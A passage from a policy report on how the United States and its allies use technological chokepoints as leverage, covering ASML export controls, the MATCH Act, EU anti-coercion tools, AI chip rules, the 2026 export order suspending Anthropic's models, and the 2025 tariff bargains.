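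The Dutch had more to lose here. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China, and that the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. It puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 33 percent, while CSIS puts it at 27 percent, perhaps because one figure counts only machines and the other includes servicing. A servicing ban would also hurt China more than a sales ban. Two Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but without maintenance the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk is less sure, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could do the same work for another employer.

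### When Congress stopped asking

In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), known as the MATCH Act. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to ban sales of all DUV immersion machines to China, except to some foreign-owned factories there, and to stop servicing advanced Chinese factories. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally were already taking concrete steps. After that, the administration would have to impose the controls itself.

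The House version would close the gap that the 2019 audit found. It would lower the content threshold from 25 percent to zero, so a single controlled American part would be enough for American controls to apply. It would also let Washington restrict how ASML uses essential components that American law already covers, which would likely include the light source. ChinaTalk calls the resulting controls nearly immutable, though the House text expires after five years.

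A House committee approved the bill on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). In June a Dutch minister took his country's objections to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). By November the Dutch foreign ministry was calling such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" in a statement (quoted in Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

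Casteels argues that Washington has the leverage, because The Hague sent people to lobby instead of applying pressure of its own. That is mostly right, but the lobbying hasn't failed. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might slip into the next year. Dutch lobbying was not the only reason. CSIS points out that the bill also conflicted with the White House's wish for calm relations with China and with the AI industry's need for memory. Chinese memory makers depend on ASML's machines, so disabling those machines would raise memory prices for American data centres too.

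CSIS also argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments can't legally impose controls beyond those in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on technology with military uses. But the Netherlands has already adopted national controls on DUV machines, which suggests that the law doesn't always prevent such controls. New ones still need time, legal work and political support, which is a good reason to object to a 150-day deadline.

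European governments have refused outright before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered the companies to resume, and Washington withdrew its sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, doubts that refusal would work now. The pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while the chip controls mainly threaten the profits of particular companies, and the Dutch and Japanese have already partly accepted American jurisdiction over chipmaking tools. I would add that ASML needs the light source from San Diego in every EUV machine it sells, so an order from The Hague to ignore Washington would be very dangerous for the company.

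### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

South Korea has a similar problem because its two memory companies have large factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi. Both factories need American tools and parts. For some years, Washington let them have these under a programme for "validated end-users", without a new licence application each time.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end this standing permission at the end of the year, and it then approved supplies for 2026 only. CSIS also describes one-year waivers that let the two companies bring in foreign DUV machines. The factories can keep running, but their owners have to apply again every year. If Seoul held back memory from American customers, Washington could let the approvals lapse.

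That would also hurt the United States, because closing two of the world's large memory factories during a memory shortage would harm American AI companies. The MATCH Act's sponsors seem to have seen this, since the bill would spare existing factories in China whose owners are headquartered outside China and other listed countries. The Koreans are therefore safest while memory is scarce, but they will be more exposed when the shortage ends, and they can't move a factory before then.

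### Closing the European market

Europe's other source of leverage is its 450 million customers. EU households spend about $10 trillion a year, less than half the American figure but well above China's. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues estimate the value of this market to the seven largest American technology companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. If all seven earned 23 percent of their revenue in Europe, as Meta does, they would make more than $500 billion a year there. Investors also expect these companies to keep growing, and their share prices reflect that. If losing Europe brought those prices down from 30 or more times annual earnings to the long-run American norm of 22, the companies would lose about 30 percent of their market value. Millions of voters would notice the loss, because about a quarter of contributions to American workplace pensions go into these companies.

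The reasoning is sound, but the numbers are only an illustration. Meta sells advertising to businesses everywhere, while Nvidia sells most of its processors to a few huge customers, many of them American. "Europe" in company accounts also covers more than the EU. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues don't expect a full exit, because Europeans need the products too.

The EU's formal means of using this market is the anti-coercion instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses, or threatens to use, measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The procedure has four steps:

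1. The European Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
2. The member states' ministers, meeting in the Council, decide whether this is coercion. At least 15 of the 27 countries must agree, and they must represent 65 percent of the EU's population. They normally have eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission tries to negotiate an end to the pressure.
4. If that fails, the Commission proposes countermeasures, and a committee of national representatives votes on them.

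No single government can veto the Council's decision, but four or more can block it if they represent over 35 percent of the population. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland would be enough. The six-month timetable is far too slow to answer a sudden cut-off of cloud services, though it might work against a bill that takes a year to get through Congress. On its face, a threat to impose American controls unless the Dutch change their own fits the regulation's definition of coercion quite well, but the Dutch have preferred to argue their case in Washington.

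The instrument can apply to digital services. Besides tariffs and export controls, its possible countermeasures include restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property rights, and exclusion from public contracts. American cloud companies mostly sell through subsidiaries in the EU, so the Commission would have to word any measure carefully to cover them.

A bigger difficulty is that Europe would be cutting off its own supplies. If Brussels barred Amazon from selling cloud services, European hospitals and ministries would suffer the same disruption they fear from Washington. Restrictions on advertising, or on royalties for software and films, would hurt Europe much less, as would barring American companies from new public contracts while letting existing contracts run. These measures would cost the companies money without interrupting services, but they would also be much weaker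 than the $500 billion figure suggests.

Europe already fines American technology companies under its competition and privacy laws, but the results are not encouraging. Under the Digital Markets Act, Apple had to pay €500 million and Meta €200 million, although the law allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. No major American company left, and American policy did not change. Washington opened trade investigations and banned the former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues take this reaction as proof that the companies can't do without Europe. It also shows that Washington will retaliate by other means when Europe acts against its technology companies.

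### Why allies rarely use what they have

Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues recommend that Europe not use ASML as leverage, even though it looks like the obvious choice. The company has more than 5,000 suppliers, and parts cross the Atlantic several times before a machine is finished, so an export ban would quickly hurt ASML itself.

Dependence on even a simple product can give another country leverage, as the Netherlands learned in the autumn of 2025. Partly under American pressure, it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. Within days, China restricted exports of the chips. Volkswagen, Nissan and Honda ran short, and Honda had to stop production for a time in North America and expected to lose 110,000 vehicles.

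Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues look instead for products that Europe makes largely by itself, and their best candidate is the medium-sized gas turbine. American data centres need their own power stations because the grid can't expand fast enough. Siemens Energy dominates the market for turbines of this size and can deliver in one to three years, while buyers of other turbines may wait up to seven. It builds them in Sweden, with important parts from Britain. If Europe served its own customers first, the delays could cost American cloud companies as much as €50 billion. Siemens Energy would lose at most €7 billion in revenue, and nothing in the short run if European customers took the turbines.

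A seven-to-one ratio is very good leverage in theory, but the EU currently has no law that would let it put European orders first unless it declares a supply crisis, and no fund to compensate Siemens Energy. The threat would also weaken as American manufacturers expanded, and Siemens Energy is already investing $1 billion in American production and grids. Withholding enriched uranium would work even more slowly. European companies supply about 80 percent of American imports, but reactors need new fuel only every 18 to 24 months and their owners keep stocks.

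The political obstacles are harder to overcome than the legal ones. Export controls are a national responsibility in the EU, so the United States can deal with the Dutch and German governments separately. Each government also has its own trade to protect. When Emmanuel Macron called for the anti-coercion instrument over Greenland in January 2026, Friedrich Merz did not join him. Germany exports more to the United States than France does, which helps explain why. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on packages in which every country gains something and loses something. That seems sensible, but a government may well refuse to accept losses to prepare for a crisis that might never come.

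Governments find it easier to refuse a request than to make a threat. The Centre for European Reform (2024) described Germany's reluctance to restrict what its optics maker Zeiss and laser maker Trumpf sold to China, and the Dutch resisted restricting servicing for more than two years. In both cases the government only had to leave things as they were. To use a chokepoint against Washington, a government would have to order a successful company to turn away customers, compensate it, and prepare for American retaliation.

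Withholding ASML's machines might hurt other allies instead of the United States. ASML earns only about 16 percent of its revenue there, and its largest customer is Taiwan's TSMC. To deprive Nvidia of chips, the Dutch would have to stop supplying Taiwan, and to restrict memory as well, they would have to cut off Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea would lose their most important industry before American companies ran out of processors. The allies would need to act together, but the anti-coercion instrument covers only the EU, which has no comparable arrangement with Japan or South Korea.

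## Whether Washington will restrict technology to allies

Like its allies, the United States would harm its own interests by using its technological chokepoints. American technology companies earn much of their revenue from allied customers, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology", according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). An ally facing a threat will therefore ask whether Washington would carry it out, and the best evidence is what Washington has done before.

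Washington has little record of restricting technology to allies. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government drew up four sets of restrictions on AI chips or models that covered allies. It never enforced the first, withdrew the second while it was still a draft, and lifted the third after 18 days. The fourth is still in force, but it lets most allies buy chips as long as they don't rent much of the computing power to Chinese companies. This record may understate how often Washington uses access to technology as leverage, because it doesn't need to issue a rule when a private threat works.

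### Eighteen favoured allies

The Biden administration released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The framework required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The same requirement applied to the weights of the largest closed models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and the owner of a closed model keeps them secret. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington had never before controlled the export of model weights.

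Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could get chips and model weights without applying for a licence each time. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could get almost nothing. All other countries could import only what Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* calls "limited quantities". Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them.

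An alliance treaty with Washington wasn't enough to guarantee access to chips. The caps would have applied to 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, even though the United States has promised to defend them. Ireland, which is neutral and has no such promise, was one of the eighteen countries exempt from the caps.

The framework was designed to keep much of the world's AI infrastructure in the United States and to channel most foreign purchases through a few American cloud companies, as Alper and Nellis later summarised it for Reuters. It required no particular concession from the capped countries, but a capped ally that wanted more computing power would often have had to rent it from those companies and would have become more dependent on them.

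The industry and some of the capped allies protested. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Its stated reason was domestic, with the Commerce Department arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions the allies' protests, but nobody outside the administration can say how much they mattered compared with the industry's. Because the caps never took effect, it is unknown what an ally would have conceded to have its cap raised.

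### A price for 200,000 chips

The Trump administration had promised to replace Biden's AI diffusion rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*. Biden's officials had started from the idea that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions. On 5 March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported that a draft they had seen would apply to everyone, with conditions that increased with the number of chips.

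| Number of chips | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a licence, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly also visits from American export-control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

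Most of these conditions would help keep chips from reaching China, but the investment condition would not, because paying for a data centre in Texas doesn't make the chips in a country's own data centres harder to smuggle. Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden, thought the rule could improve security but worried that its global scope pointed to a plan to gain "negotiation leverage with allies". The Commerce Department lent some support to this concern when it said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

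This was the closest that Washington came to openly exchanging technology for money. Few allied buyers would have had to invest in America, however. The European Commission plans around 100,000 chips for each of its largest AI computing centres, the "gigafactories", so these would have needed government assurances but no investment. The investment condition would have affected more buyers as data centres grew.

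The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report. A government website recorded the withdrawal without explanation, and an official told reporters only that discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Allies or chipmakers may have objected. Officials may also have realized that limiting sales would conflict with the chip purchases allies had promised in trade deals. Allies can infer that officials seriously considered charging for access, but without knowing why they stopped, allies have little basis for predicting whether they would try again.

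### The order to Anthropic

Washington has cut whole allied countries off from an American AI product only once, in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in health care, power and water, were already using Mythos to check their systems, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

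Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against hacking.

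At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the researchers' findings were minor and that other public models could produce them too. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testers later agreed that Fable's safeguards had been extraordinarily strong even before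 the company improved them. If so, the risk was probably smaller than the government's response suggested.

The order made no exception for close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had to stop mid-task, and government users in allied countries who had no remedy under their contracts.

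The damage was limited, though, because Anthropic's other models kept running, including the less powerful Opus 4.8. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's framework, V° was probably not far below V for most customers, since they lost only the difference between Fable and the next-best model, and for less than three weeks. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much an ally would suffer, or concede, if it lost all American models at once.

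### How allies answered

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after the shutdown. Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of such models, but he criticised its reaction as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could shut off at any moment (Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation broke down.

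At dinner on the first evening, representatives of several countries raised the problem with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Diplomats told Reuters that they had discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the models despite the restrictions. The White House replied that it was in open communication with its allies and remained committed to dealing with the security concerns. Macron said he expected progress within weeks.

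Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said "We are a trusted partner", and the Commission argued that safety measures should not discriminate against such partners. Bertuzzi notes that the timing was bad, since the order treated Europeans like everyone else just as the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was more conciliatory, praising American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and arguing that both sides gained if Europeans used the best models. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published by the French AI and Digital Council on 15 June, warned that cutting off foreign users was becoming normal.

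The allies asked for access and warned that American companies would lose customers. Accounts of the summit mention no threat to close a market or withhold an export, and three days would have been too short to organise one. Chavez takes the request for a trusted-partner scheme as a sign that allies want secure access more than they want to leave. One would expect the more dependent side to behave this way, at least while it still hopes to get the product back.

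### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The phrase had meant allies in Évian, but in the letter it meant more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the partners' foreign employees could also use the model. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a Canadian power company could not.

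The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick cited his officials' evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had by then trained a new filter and found that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about misuse faster, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The published accounts record no concession by any ally.

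Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. By 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to some American organisations and was still discussing access for the rest with Washington. The EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access by September, after negotiations, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this delay Washington caused, because Anthropic had chosen Mythos users carefully from the start.

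### A cut-off or a clumsy safety measure

Critics of Europe's dependence see the June order as proof that Washington can cut off its allies overnight. Washington needed only a letter, and it gave no warning and published no criteria. Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the law offered no protection in the short run, even though there were legal objections. Mayer Brown points out that the department's earlier advice had not treated remote use of software as an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

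The Trump administration banned Britain, an ally, from using America's best models after agreeing in December 2025 to let China buy Nvidia's second-most advanced chips. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised Trump on AI, was astonished. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, drew the same contrast between the treatment of China and Canada. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to these models is a privilege that the United States can withdraw within days, even from allies.

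The other reading is that Washington improvised a safety measure and gave allies little thought. The order demanded nothing from them, so no concession from them could have ended it. One stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests a general worry about hacking.

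The choice of export controls also fits the safety reading. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so officials who want to restrict a model have to stretch laws made for other purposes. An export control can only restrict foreigners, whatever the official's concern. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, thinks the government overstated the danger and calls for stricter rules on software safety instead. His criticism is compatible with the safety reading, because officials can panic about a danger without trying to gain power over their allies.

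The safety interpretation explains more of what happened. If the order was coercive, its target was Anthropic. Bove cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company then lost its newest products while it was preparing to go public, and by the end it had promised the government closer cooperation. It faced the choice that Clayton and colleagues describe, to comply or lose access, but in this case Washington was using its power over the company's customers to pressure an American firm.

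Allies still have good reason to worry. A hospital that loses a model it relies on is harmed just as much even though the order was aimed at China. Washington accepted harm to its allies as a side effect of pursuing another goal. That is enough to justify keeping a backup, though it is weaker evidence than critics suggest that Washington would deliberately hurt allies to win a concession.

Restricting allies' access may also be easier for Washington next time. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checks nationality, or that supplies its best model only to approved organisations, could obey a similar order without disconnecting any Americans. The second letter already worked this way for Mythos. Washington would still have to accept a loss of foreign revenue, but not complaints from millions of American users. An approval system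 also lets officials grant or refuse access to each country separately, unlike a ban on all foreigners.

The most believable threat may therefore be a delay. If Washington made allies wait three months for a new model, American companies would lose some sales but keep their customers, who would go on using the older model. With a complete cut-off, the companies would lose both. The delay could matter a great deal in cyber defence, but hardly at all for summarising documents.

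### What allies can get in December 2026

The rules are now much looser for models than for chips, at least on paper.

| What a customer in an allied country wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Hardware to run it |
| A closed model on general release, such as Fable 5 | An ordinary account with the supplier |
| A model for selected users, such as Mythos 5 | The company's approval and, in practice, Washington's consent |
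| Advanced chips, in most allied countries | No licence, unless the data centre will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries |
| Advanced chips in Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States |

In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally abolished the Diffusion Framework, including its special export classification for model weights. Nothing comparable has replaced it. The government relies instead on an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary 30-day security review before a model's release (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. When NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, Washington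 was still deciding which allies could use the models with the strongest hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). Allies have no published list of conditions to meet, and the Commerce Department can still send a company another private letter.

A detailed rule on chips has been in force since 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the processors they may not import. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will supply such companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which date from 2022. The limit therefore affects fairly small data centres as well as very large ones. Operators that already supply more have 90 days to get a licence. Systems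 that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Brazil is formally a major non-NATO ally. American companies don't need a licence for their own data centres in these countries if the exporter reports the shipments. A Thai company that can't get chips may therefore have to rent them from Amazon or Microsoft, much as it would have under the Diffusion Framework.

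Unlike the June order, this rule places a demand on foreign governments. The department will look for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. The threat is quite believable, partly because the demand is so small. Most allied governments won't much mind if their data centres have to turn away large Chinese customers, so Washington will seldom have to punish anyone. The same penalties might not work for a demand that allied voters hated.

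Washington also shares some of what its AI companies discover. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that its American partner had told it, through classified channels, about a new weakness in encryption now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). American AI companies had reported such discoveries to their own government. Britain benefited from the warning, although Washington decided when to give it.

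### The promise to the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has no defence treaty with the United States, but it has a clearer promise of American chips than any European ally has. Under an AI partnership between the two governments, Washington has promised continued access as long as the UAE keeps to agreed security standards, with audits and joint oversight. After the partnership's first working group met in the spring of 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad", according to Chavez.

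The UAE has long been in a group of countries for which Washington requires chip licences. The November rule keeps that requirement, but Emirati buyers have been told to expect approval. Germany has no such promise, mainly because its buyers don't need permission now, and nobody has promised that this will last.

Washington's promise to the UAE covers chips but not AI models, so it didn't protect Emirati users when the June order barred all foreigners from Fable and Mythos. It also isn't a law, and a later president could drop it. Chavez expects that breaking such a public and repeated commitment would damage Washington's reputation. That gives the promise some value, but the same could be said of many commitments to NATO allies.

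Washington went further with GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade it. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. An American company that hosts an AI model has to keep it running every day and can stop at any time, so allies who want a guarantee would have to rely on Washington's word.

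## What decided the tariff bargains: technology, market access or military protection

In 2025 the European Union, Japan and South Korea promised about $1.5 trillion of investment in the United States and accepted higher tariffs on most of what they sell there. The United States has won nothing comparable by restricting chips or AI models. Many Europeans said their side made concessions because American troops and nuclear weapons defend them. If they are right, military protection matters more than either technology or money.

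### The case that protection comes first

Besch and Varma raise the objection to their own forecast that America's other forms of power in Europe would disappear if it stopped defending the continent. They accept that military protection has historically been its most effective form of power there, and expect the next decade to test whether that remains true.

The case for military protection rests partly on what an ally could lose without it. An ally that loses its protector may lose territory, which is worse than the year of serious disruption it might face after losing its cloud provider. Allies also have no alternative supplier of this protection. European forces rely on the United States for early warning, missile defence, attacks on enemy air defences, long-range precision strikes and much of their command system. Besch and Varma think many of these would take a decade or more to replace,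 and Europe isn't yet seriously trying to replace the nuclear umbrella.

Military protection may also explain why allies are willing to depend on American technology. A government is unlikely to let a foreign company hold its tax records if it expects that company's home country to become an enemy. China and Russia, which do expect this of the United States, have spent years building their own systems. If the alliance ended, European ministries would have a much stronger reason to do the same, whatever the cost.

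Ukraine, a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, provides the most dramatic evidence. After Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, Washington suspended arms deliveries and then, on 5 March, intelligence sharing. Ukrainian forces used this intelligence to find targets and get warning of missile attacks. At talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, Kyiv accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire on condition that Russia did too, and Washington agreed to lift both suspensions.

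Ukraine conceded in six days, even faster than Britain did at Suez. But it gave up little, because Russia didn't accept the ceasefire and so Ukraine never had to observe it. Ukraine was also losing soldiers every day, so it had much less time to hold out than Germany or Japan would have in a trade dispute.

The episode is also hard to classify, because much of what Washington withheld was data. It suspended Ukrainian users' access to images they had received through a US government programme from Maxar, an American satellite company. This could equally be called cutting off a digital service.

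The same is true of modern weapons. More than a dozen allies have bought the F-35 fighter, which needs American software updates, files that help its sensors recognise enemy radars, and spare parts from a pool that the United States manages. The F-35 programme office denied in March 2025 that the aircraft has a kill switch, but Washington could weaken an ally's fleet by withholding files and parts. Without new files the aircraft would still fly, but it would become easier to shoot down as enemy defences changed, and fewer would be fit to fly as parts wore out. Besch and Varma note that export controls also let Washington decide how allies may use many American weapons and to whom they may resell them. Allies that buy American protection therefore also come to depend on American technology.

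The argument that civilian dependence also followed from the alliance is weaker. Listed companies in Ireland, which is neutral, rely on American technology about as heavily as those in Norway, a founding member of NATO. Companies in Finland and Sweden, which joined only in 2023 and 2024, are also among the most reliant. They bought American software because it was good. The alliance doesn't explain why this dependence arose, though it may be why governments didn't worry about it.

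The United States would also lose by withdrawing from Europe, where it has roughly 70,000 military personnel and more than thirty permanent bases. It tried to use allied bases for its 2026 campaign against Iran. Besch and Varma think this potential loss makes a threat of mass withdrawal less believable.

### Six demands

The tariff disputes are a useful test because Washington made similar demands of countries it protects and countries it doesn't. The table covers the main cases involving allies.

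| Ally | American demand | Threat | Concession | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, July to August 2025 | Lower trade barriers, more purchases and investment | A 30% tariff | A 15% tariff on most exports, no EU tariffs on American industrial goods, and pledges to buy energy, chips and arms | Brussels cited certainty for exporters, security and Ukraine |
| Japan, July to September 2025 | Investment and easier access for American goods | A 25% tariff, on top of one already imposed on cars | A 15% tariff and $550 billion of investment | Tokyo cited relief for its carmakers |
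| South Korea, July to November 2025 | Investment and easier access for American goods | A 25% tariff | A 15% tariff and $350 billion of investment | Seoul wanted terms as good as its competitors' |
| Canada, June 2025 | An end to its digital services tax | An end to trade talks, and a new tariff | Canada dropped the tax | Ottawa wanted to restart the talks |
| Countries that tax or regulate American platforms, August 2025 | Repeal of the taxes and rules | Tariffs and restrictions on chip exports | None from the EU | Trump said the measures discriminated against American companies |
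| Britain, December 2025 | Progress on food standards, digital tax and other barriers | A pause in a technology agreement | None known when the pause became public | American officials cited slow progress in trade talks |

### What the EU promised at Turnberry

Trump and Ursula von der Leyen reached their deal at Trump's golf course in Turnberry, Scotland, on 27 July 2025. The two sides then published different accounts of it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU - US joint statement*. They needed until 21 August to agree on a common text, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025).

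The text of the US-EU deal isn't legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) points out. Its wording is firmer for the United States than for Europe. The United States "commits" to a general tariff of 15 percent, including the ordinary duty, except on goods whose ordinary duty is already higher. The EU "intends" to buy $750 billion of American energy through 2028 and at least $40 billion of AI chips. It "plans" to buy many more American weapons, and European companies "are expected" to invest another $600 billion. The Commission can't order companies to invest or national armies to buy American weapons. To meet the energy target, Europe would have to roughly triple its energy purchases from the United States compared with 2024.

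By Besch and Varma's account, the $40 billion promised for chips is nearly twice the $23 billion that the EU's InvestAI programme sets aside for its AI gigafactories. The promise may still have been a small concession for Europe, because no European company makes a rival to Nvidia's best processors and European data centres would have bought many of them anyway. Washington's gain from it was mainly commercial.

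In the next lines of the joint statement, the United States makes mild use of its technological leverage. The EU plans to adopt security rules in line with American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Once these rules are in place, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate" chip exports. Washington was offering easier access to chips in return for help in keeping them from China and other countries. Many European governments shared that aim, so the EU probably found this easy to concede.

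The EU gave up less on its digital laws. It confirmed it wouldn't introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge the heaviest users of their networks, such as Google and Netflix. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". But the joint statement doesn't mention the Digital Markets Act, and the EU kept that law, under which the Commission had already fined Apple and Meta.

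Besch and Varma think the EU accepted such an unequal deal to keep the American security guarantee and to keep Washington involved in negotiations over Ukraine. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, gave a similar reason at the time, telling reporters that the deal was also about security and Ukraine. His statement is good evidence, though a politician defending an unpopular deal has an obvious reason to mention security. He also defended the deal on commercial grounds, presenting the 15 percent tariff as an all-inclusive maximum for most exports, including cars, according to Report's *EU and US publish Joint Statement on transatlantic trade and investment* (2025). Most European cars had faced a 27.5 percent tariff.

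### What Japan and South Korea promised

Japan's pledge has the strictest terms. Under a memorandum of September 2025, the American president chooses the projects after consultations, and Japan then has 45 working days to provide the money. The two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, after which the United States keeps 90 percent. If Japan refuses to fund a project, Washington may again raise tariffs on Japanese goods, a threat that applies to each new project until January 2029. In February 2026 the two governments announced the first three projects, worth $36 billion, most of it for a gas-fired power plant in Ohio.

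South Korea's $350 billion pledge shows how a shortage of dollars can limit what an ally can concede. Washington wanted much of the money in cash, but Seoul's foreign reserves were only a little over $400 billion. In September 2025 President Lee Jae-myung warned that paying without a currency swap with the United States could cause a crisis like the one in 1997. The final agreement, in November, divided the pledge into $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion in cash, with the cash payments limited to $20 billion a year. Korea's dependence on dollars helped it in the negotiations because Washington had little to gain from bankrupting the country.

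In the Korean agreement, Washington also backed Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, and Seoul promised to raise defence spending to 3.5 percent of national income and to buy $25 billion of American weapons by 2030. Military protection was therefore openly part of the bargain, but the published terms cover paying for it and expanding it, and contain no threat to withdraw it.

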